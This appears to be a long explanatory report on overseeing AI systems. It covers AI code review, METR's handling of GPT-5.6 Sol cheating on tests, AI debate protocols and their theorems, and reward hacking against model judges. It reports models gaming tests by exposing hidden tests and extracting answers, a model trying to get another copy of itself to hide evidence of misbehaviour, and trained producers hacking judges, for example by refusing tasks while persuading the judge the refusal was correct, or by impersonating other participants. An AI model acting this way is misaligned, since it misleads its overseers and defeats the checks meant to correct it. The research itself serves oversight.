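| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |

Humans approved roughly another half of the pull requests without commenting, and that share hardly changed. Most of the reviewers' extra work therefore went into approvals that don't record what the reviewer looked at.

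This did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues point out that both measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and did not measure how many bugs its AI reviewers missed. If those reviewers also leave no comment when unsure, as OpenAI's does, then the only safeguard for some of the company's code is now that an AI reviewer did not comment on it.

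Developers disagree about whether that is acceptable. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM is in the first camp, and its instructions to agents forbid human review of code.

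### When the agent cheats

METR (2026), an organization that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, had to decide how to score cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

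A run in which the agent cheats can pass an outcome check, so the score depends on how evaluators count any cheating they find in the trajectory. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then be below 20 hours, 20 hours, or above 20 hours, respectively.

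METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ far more than this.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting the runs as failures could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

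All of this concerns only the cheating that METR detected. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, though it thinks that prompts and task wording also affect the rate. If a future model had a lower detected rate, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection, particularly since OpenAI reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

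### When there is no test to pass

An honest agent can also fail in ways that no automatic test would detect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

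The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without help. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. They still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper tested a few signals that a model might provide, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed. Each experiment could have been run correctly, so a checker that only confirmed the results against the code would have missed the main fault.

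The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. With only two papers, the experiment also can't establish how often agents fail at research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' work like a referee. It saw only the finished paper and did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

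Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case the models' reviews could serve as a reward in training. But they acknowledge that the experiment can't establish this. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. A proper test would also need papers that deserve acceptance.

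## Debate between two models: protocol and theorems

The model that refereed the agents' research papers mixed serious objections with minor ones. A judge who can't follow the work may be unable to tell them apart, and may believe an objection that is false. Debate adds a second model that wins by answering such objections. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions whose answers people can't judge directly.

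### The protocol and its central assumption

Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A person then reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and reinforcement learning trains both models to win. After training, users can take a model's opening answer without running the debate.

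"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose it. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. If both debaters always make their strongest reply, the outcome of that line is evidence about the lines they didn't pursue.

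The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and training that finds the winning strategy should produce honest models. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Later theorems describe idealized settings in which an honest debater provably has the advantage.

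### A dispute over 1,024 clauses

Suppose an agent has drafted a contract with 1,024 clauses, and two debaters disagree about how many are sound. Alice correctly says 1,003. Bob says 1,004 because he wrongly counts clause 700 as sound. The judge has time to read only one clause.

Each debater states how many clauses are sound in each half of the contract. Their totals differ, so they must disagree about at least one of the halves. The debate continues with a half they disagree about, which they divide in the same way.

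| Halvings so far | Clauses in dispute | Alice's count | Bob's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 1,003 | 1,004 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 500 | 501 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | 251 | 252 |
| 9 | 699 to 700 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 700 | 0 | 1 |

After ten halvings, only clause 700 is left. The judge reads it, finds it faulty, and rules for Alice. The judge has also checked that each pair of subtotals adds up, which stops Bob from changing his total along the way. A contract with a million clauses would need only ten more halvings.

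The judge does little work because the debaters do the rest. Alice has to know the correct count for every part of the contract that might come into dispute. The method also requires one debater to be right. If Alice had said 1,004 and Bob 1,005, both totals would have been wrong, but one of them would still have won. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able models, one of them truthful, and instead studies proofs by a single untrusted model.

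### DEBATE = PSPACE

The clause example is a small case of a general theorem by Irving and colleagues about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. They prove that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judging procedure under which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The number of statements in the debate also grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

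The proof treats the judge as a program H that reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if Alice wins. If Alice makes a single statement x, she can win when

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1.

This describes the problems in NP, where someone supplies a solution and the judge checks it. If Bob may reply with y, Alice can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

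Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and if the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE. Debate can't decide questions outside PSPACE, because a computer with limited memory can play through all possible debates one at a time. With 100 statements and two options for each, the judge reads one of about 10^30 possible debates.

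The theorem establishes that a winning strategy exists for the side that is right. It assumes that the debaters find this strategy, that they have unlimited computing power, and that H never errs. The paper's own example, counting the primes below 2^n, shows how much computation an honest debater may need. The debate works like the one about clauses, and the judge only has to test one number at the end. But the best method the paper cites for finding the count takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 400 that is about 10^60, so no real debater could compute the right total. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

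### Cross-examination

A more realistic theorem has to limit the honest debater's computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves such a theorem for arguments whose every step a person could check, given enough time. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time at most proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The dishonest debater can't win even with unlimited computing power.

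The simplest version of the protocol uses cross-examination. Alice writes out the entire argument, which may have 10,000 steps. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier ones it depends on. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by working through the argument himself. The judge may also question separate copies of a debater that can't see each other's answers, which makes it harder for the debater to keep a false story consistent. Creating such a copy of a language model only requires removing the earlier messages from its input. The result relativizes, meaning it still holds when steps can consult an oracle, so it also covers arguments with steps that only human judgment can settle.

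Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of such a debate the judge has to read. They represent the problem as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its result and its two inputs, which for a circuit with s gates takes at most

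log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For 1,024 gates that is 13 bits, and for a trillion gates about 43. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input, regardless of how hard the problem is. That is too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input, and the guaranteed maximum grows slowly with circuit size. Even so, the judge reads very few bits. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether it holds when their power is limited.

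### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a step in an argument is right. The 2024 paper therefore includes a version in which each judgment is a probability, such as the chance that a random rater would say yes. At each step, Alice states this probability. Both debaters then supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine whether the step's answer is yes or no, so neither debater can rig the result. Bob may stop the debate at any step and challenge the probability Alice stated. The judge then puts that step to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict.

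The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this, raters examine only that study. The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure.

This guarantee requires that small errors in individual judgments have only a small effect on the final result. The paper calls a procedure K-Lipschitz if

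change in the probability of a final yes < K × largest change in the probability of any single yes.

A procedure might pick one of the 1,024 clauses at random and report whether raters consider it sound. If each clause's probability of a yes falls by 0.1 percentage points, the probability of a final yes also falls by 0.1 points, so K is about 1. A different procedure might approve the contract only if raters consider every clause sound. If each clause's probability of a yes falls from 100% to 99.9%, the probability that all 1,024 pass falls from 100% to 36%, so K is at least 640.

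The number of human judgments grows with K², so the second procedure would need about 400,000 times as many as the first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that computing a result exactly is hardly meaningful if tiny errors can overturn it. Yet they motivate their work with laws and contracts in which a misplaced comma has cost millions. It is natural to require every clause in such documents to be sound, but the protocol for uncertain judgments handles that requirement badly.

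Even in the favourable case, K = 1, the paper's constants mean that the judge has to estimate the share of raters who say yes to within about a sixth of a percentage point, and the protocol requires about 20 million judgments to settle one challenge. A tighter proof could reduce this number, but an ordinary opinion poll with that margin of error would still need about 350,000 answers. The number of judgments is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, so the mathematics is probably sound, and the practical doubts are about the number of judgments and the theorem's assumptions.

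### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to write even when a model's own reasoning is short. In recursive debate, Alice instead breaks a claim into sub-claims, Bob disputes one, and Alice breaks that one down further. The debaters then write out only the part of the argument they disagree about.

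Barnes and Christiano tried debates with human debaters and judges, and reported a serious problem with this approach in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal flaw was very hard to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and knew of no fix.

A standard example uses prime numbers. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes. Bob runs a quick test and correctly says that x is not prime. Alice says x is prime. She argues that a number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, that x has no factor in the lower half of that range, and that it has none in the upper half.

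One of the last two claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without factoring x. No known method can factor such a number in a reasonable time, so he has to guess. It takes about 1,000 halvings to narrow the range to a single number, so his chance of arriving at the factor is about one in 10^300. In almost every debate, the judge finds that the final number doesn't divide x and rules for Alice, who wins without knowing where the factor is.

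In the contract debate, Alice could find the false subtotal by checking each clause. Here the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the false step. This makes lying easier than refuting the lie, whereas the debate method relies on lying being harder.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) responds by dropping the requirement that the honest debater find the flaw. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the procedure as follows. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks the sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the debate continues with that one until it reaches a sub-claim simple enough for a judge to decide. The prover earns rewards by showing that estimates were wrong, and the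 estimator loses less when its estimates are accurate.

Suppose an argument has 100 sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither model can tell which. In ordinary recursive debate, an honest Bob has a 1% chance of disputing the right one, so the prover can usually win without knowing where the flaw is. As the estimator, Bob can instead give each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. To win against these estimates, the prover would have to pick out sub-claims whose real chance is higher or lower than 99%, which it can't do without knowing where the flaw is.

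But the flaw is still hidden, and estimates of 99% don't show whether the main claim is true. If the main claim needs all 100 sub-claims, a single error makes it false, yet the estimates are almost the same with or without that error. The method therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities don't greatly change the verdict on the main claim. Alice's argument that x is prime isn't stable, because one factor anywhere in the range refutes it.

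This requirement also restricts honest provers. If a true claim has only a fragile argument for it, the method doesn't guarantee that an honest prover can win. The claim must also break down, within a reasonable number of levels, into sub-claims that a judge can decide.

The guarantee is that for every strategy a dishonest prover might adopt, the estimator has a strategy that defeats it. However, the right reply may depend on the prover's strategy in a complicated way, so training has to keep finding new replies as the prover changes. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a small share of verdicts may be wrong.

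Guan and Hou tried to train models to play this game, starting with a language model of about a billion parameters and using questions about long passages. They report that training never reached the honest strategies, and that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou think that lack of scale is not the only cause, because training doesn't necessarily find the strategies that are optimal in game theory. That is plausible, but up to 100 rounds of training with such a small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

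### Arguments that one error can overturn

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that weakens two of these assumptions. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does, and this guarantee applies to each question separately. Alice again breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

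Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking a false one. If Alice had said 50, a single false claim could be enough to mislead, and Bob's chance of picking it would be only 2%.

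The theorem measures this sensitivity by a number ρ (rho), called fractional block sensitivity in complexity theory. To compute it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If exactly two thirds of a large number of papers are said to support the assumption, ρ is 4. For a contract in which all 1,024 clauses must be sound, ρ is 1,024.

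Bob uses the same weights to decide how often to pick each sub-claim. If the main claim is false, this gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim. He only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false.

The chances multiply over the levels of the debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing a debate over a false claim. Repeating the debate 191 times raises the chance of catching the false claim to at least 95%. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims at the bottom level, almost a million.

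Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as an oracle can do fundamentally better, because the number of judgments must grow at least in proportion to ρ^d for d levels. This lower bound would not apply to a protocol that used some known structure in human judgments, but nobody has yet shown what that structure could be. The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so it still cannot establish a claim whose only argument is fragile.

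### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater can follow the rules, win with a true claim, and still influence what the judge believes about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using evidence chosen to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about the cause, which was not under debate.

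In the protocol where Alice states a probability for each step, she can convey a hidden fact by making every probability slightly too high or slightly too low, depending on the fact. Each error is too small for a challenge to succeed, so her chance of winning hardly changes. But if the bias is Δ and there are T steps, the information she leaks grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until the record has revealed essentially the whole fact.

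With the constants from the 2024 paper and K = 1, the bias must stay below 1/2,400. By this formula, conveying a large part of the hidden fact would take on the order of six million steps. Choosing which true evidence to present, as in the bridge example, could influence a judge much faster, but the theorem does not measure that effect.

Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which Bob can also challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves a consistent bias. Over a window of W steps, the smallest bias the check reliably catches shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. With this check, a biased Alice wins less than 1% of the time, while an unbiased one still wins at least 60%. The judge has to examine every step in the window, so debate saves less of the judge's effort. The check may also miss an influence that doesn't push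 the probabilities in a constant direction.

### Errors by the judge

All of these theorems define the right answer by human judgments, so they do not cover a judge who is wrong about the world. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, including whether debate could still work if human judgments were wrong on some limited set of questions.

A low average error rate is not enough, because a debate makes the whole decision depend on one small question, and a dishonest debater may be able to choose that question. In the clause example, suppose the judge would mistake one of the 21 faulty clauses for a sound one but judge every other clause correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%. If Bob knows which clause it is, he can claim a total of 1,004 by counting it as sound. The halvings then lead to that clause, and the judge rules for Bob's false total every time.

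Random errors cause a different problem. In the example with 191 repeated debates, a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true claims would have an 85% chance of ruling against an honest Alice at least once. The protocol could allow a few losses, but it would then need more debates to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether adding rhetorical devices to one side of a debate with a known answer gives that side an advantage with human judges. The experiment used only debates in which the added rhetoric had already moved a language model's verdict towards the intended side. This selects especially promising manipulations, so the results don't show how often ordinary debates mislead people. The test is still relevant to training, because training models to win would favour such manipulations.

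### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, sets out what such an argument would have to show if developers relied on debate to make a model honest. It uses prover-estimator debate as its example and lists ways each claim could fail.

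The developers would have to show that the structure of the debate favours true answers. It may not do so when the answer depends on knowledge from experience that nobody can spell out as an argument. For example, a researcher who has seen many projects may correctly judge that a plan won't work but be unable to derive this from simpler claims. According to the sketch, this problem is especially plausible in AI research, where much depends on such judgment, and cross-examination avoids it but prover-estimator debate does not.

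Debate would also require limiting the judges' systematic errors. In most debates the judge would be a model that imitates people, because human time is too expensive. Both the people's judgments and the model's imitation of them would therefore have to be accurate enough. Systematic errors matter more than random ones because the debaters would learn to exploit them, for example by making emotional appeals.

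Developers can measure these errors directly in mathematics and other fields with known answers, but the results may not carry over to questions without known answers, which are the ones that need debate. It is also unknown how small the systematic error has to be. The sketch expresses tentative optimism that better procedures can improve human judgments. A dishonest debater can steer towards a judge's weak points, so developers would need to measure errors on questions chosen by a capable opponent as well as on typical ones.

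Holland and colleagues note that such a case depends on further assumptions about training and deployment. The theorems show that honest strategies can win, but developers would still need evidence that their model had learned one and would keep following it once deployed.

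## Training a model against a model judge

Benchmarks measure a judge's error rates on answers that nobody has adapted to that judge. Reinforcement learning against the judge adapts the answers to it, because training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common whether or not they deserved their scores. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of a producer's answers before training, and its only mistake is to accept wrong answers that share one feature. Training can spread that feature to almost every answer. The judge would then accept nearly all of the wrong ones, and the 99% figure would no longer apply.

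### Which weakness a producer finds first

Training can only reinforce something the producer already does occasionally. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a producer will exploit first. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiply how often the producer writes it by how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

Suppose the producer writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% are bad answers of kind A and the judge accepts 60% of them, the producer gets about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step from kind A. If 0.5% are bad answers of kind B and the judge accepts 90%, it gets about 1.2 from kind B. The producer will probably learn to produce kind A first, even though the judge is worse at rejecting kind B.

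To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems against seven judges. They tracked 14 kinds of answer that contain no solution but that some judges accept. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The product correctly predicted which kind of answer the model exploited first in all 12 of those runs, while the false acceptance rate alone did so in 6.

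A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the product scored 0.974 at separating exploited from unexploited kinds, while the judge's accuracy scored 0.379. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while another with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one of three.

The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the average for eight answers to the same problem. An accepted answer scores 0.54 if the judge accepts six of the eight, but 2.47 if it accepts only one. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one accepted, so it changes the model much more than it would if most of the eight were accepted.

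The experiment doesn't show how soon an ordinary producer would find these weaknesses. The original model almost never wrote answers that exploited them, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of such answers to an earlier stage of its training. Without those examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The prediction also covers only the start of exploitation. In several runs, another kind of exploitation, which the judge accepted even more often, later replaced the first.

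### Judges that reason before they score

An obvious response is to use a better judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Yale and Meta, compared judges that reason in writing before giving a score with judges that give one immediately. The tasks were general user requests, such as short essays, that have no single right answer. The reference judge was a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The smaller judges were trained on its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9, and it later graded the models trained against those judges.

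Every producer trained against a judge that didn't reason eventually hacked its reward. Its scores from that judge rose towards 9 while its scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Producers trained against some of the reasoning judges scored well with both the judge they were trained against and the reference judge.

The judges' agreement with the reference judge, measured before they were used to train any producer, did not predict these results. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

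| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Producers' final scores from reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, given the reference judge's criteria for each task | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
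| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

The high scores were misleading. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these producers, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks and instead refused each request, surrounding the refusal with text meant to persuade a judge that refusing was correct. The reference judge kept giving such outputs high scores even after the researchers changed its instructions to target this pattern.

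The same strategy worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1. The producer, an 8-billion-parameter model, beat the benchmark's baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. A judge that learned to reason like the reference judge may also have picked up its weaknesses, so a producer that learns to fool one can fool the other.

### More convincing answers that are no more correct

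Liu and colleagues had to read outputs to discover the problem, but researchers can measure it directly on tasks with known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and learn from those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. It accepted 65% of its wrong answers before training and 91% after. Larger models and models from other companies also accepted more of its wrong answers after the training.

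No such gap appeared when Zhou kept the training method the same but rewarded correct answers instead, so the judge's reward caused the gap rather than the method.

The producer's accuracy limits how far a judge can overestimate it. With accuracy p, true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f, the judge accepts a share pt + (1 − p)f of all answers. Subtracting p gives the overestimate:

(1 − p)f − p(1 − t), which is at most 1 − p.

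When a producer is right 20% of the time, a judge can overestimate its accuracy by at most 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured an overestimate of 74. The producer did this badly on easy problems only because Zhou had it answer without reasoning first. When it could reason, the overestimate was 9 to 13 points. The 74-point figure is more relevant to tasks that a producer usually gets wrong even when it reasons. Exploitation isn't inevitable there either, since it appeared in three of five runs in a repeat with a Gemma model.

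Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the producer's. With this requirement, the judge's false acceptance rate was 0.012, even though it could see the producer's answer throughout. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject when unsure left the rate at 0.72. Apparently, a judge that hasn't first written down its own answer tends to reason towards the one it is shown. In another experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the producer's answer, and the training reward came from comparing the two answers. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

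A judge that first commits to its own independent answer can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. The method therefore helps only if the judge can solve the task. On programming problems where a judge chose among 16 programs, committing first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 38 to 23 points. It raised a 1.7-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 59 to 64 points, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare exactly, and it helps little when the producer is more capable than the judge.

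### Adding a critic that learns too

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether a critic could help in that case. The producer was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout training. The tasks were competition mathematics problems, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure results. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The producer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

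For each problem, the producer writes a solution and the critic writes a short critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If a share r of the votes favours the producer, the producer receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r. A single model plays both producer and critic and learns from both roles. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that the critic's only purpose is to make the training reward more accurate.

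The researchers compared this with training against the same judge without a critic, and with training on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Relying on the judge alone instead of the true answers cost 4.7 percentage points, and debate regained 2.1 of them:

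(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues report this as "45% of the gap recovered". The figure is imprecise, partly because the top accuracy comes from a single run. If the top accuracy were 75.9%, the lower end of that run's 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap. The researchers also give a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

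The difference after the peak matters more, because developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall on a task without known answers. They need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, the correlation was stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

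When the producer was trained without a critic, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating another participant by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The producer trained with a critic didn't learn to impersonate other participants, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared problems flawed.

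Slower training could explain part of the benefit. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Both differences would delay hacking as well as learning, so a baseline trained at the same reduced rate would be a fairer comparison. However, when the researchers matched producers and critics from different stages of a debate run, neither role improved consistently after about 40% of training. This makes it less likely that the debate runs had not trained long enough for hacking to begin.

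Kenton and colleagues also found that rewards from a judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards based on true answers. They suggest that a way to fool the judge may work on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, a producer could learn to hack its reward everywhere from a small number of problems on which the judge is easy to fool.

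### Weaker judges and players told to mislead

Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Its verdicts then deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the producer could also rebut the critique. Accuracy was lowest without a critic and highest with a rebuttal. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

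The debates with the weakened judge were poorly argued, however. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the producer had misread the problem. In rebuttals, the producer used capital letters and made accusations. The verdicts improved even though many of the debaters' statements were false or irrelevant. Kenton and colleagues say this isn't the behaviour they had hoped for.

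In another test, the producer was prompted to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in runs without it, whether or not there was a critic. In a further test, both the producer and the critic were prompted to mislead the weakened judge. Accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were worse.

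Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, because a misleading tendency that the model has learned may be harder to train away than an instruction in a prompt. Debate also gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win, and Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

### Word limits and the balance of the game

In most runs, the critic was prompted to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding lowers its reward. A critic told from the start to argue against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

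The model could write more accurate critiques, but it struggled to convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues kept the producer fixed and trained only the critic, using the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for giving a correct verdict itself, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changes its first assessment. In either case, the judge's verdict doesn't reflect everything the critic knows, which limits how much debate can improve the reward.

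Misleading the judge was easier. In early runs with no limit on critique length, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, the producer has nothing to learn from, because right and wrong solutions both receive a reward of 0. The critic also has an advantage because it can adapt its critique to a finished solution, while the producer has to anticipate every objection.

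The game stayed balanced enough for training to work with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and peak accuracy was similar at all three. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

The main result is therefore about debate with short critiques. A subtle error in a long solution may take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that prevents bluster can also exclude a valid objection. Finding a suitable limit also takes some trial and error. In mathematics, researchers can use the true answers to check whether a limit works, but on a task without known answers they would have to choose one with much less evidence.

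### Other experiments on debate training

An earlier experiment, *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Training the debaters through self-play made the judge more accurate. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the researchers assigned debaters the wrong answer to defend half of the time. Because the debaters didn't choose their answers, the experiment couldn't test whether training by debate makes a producer's own answers more accurate.

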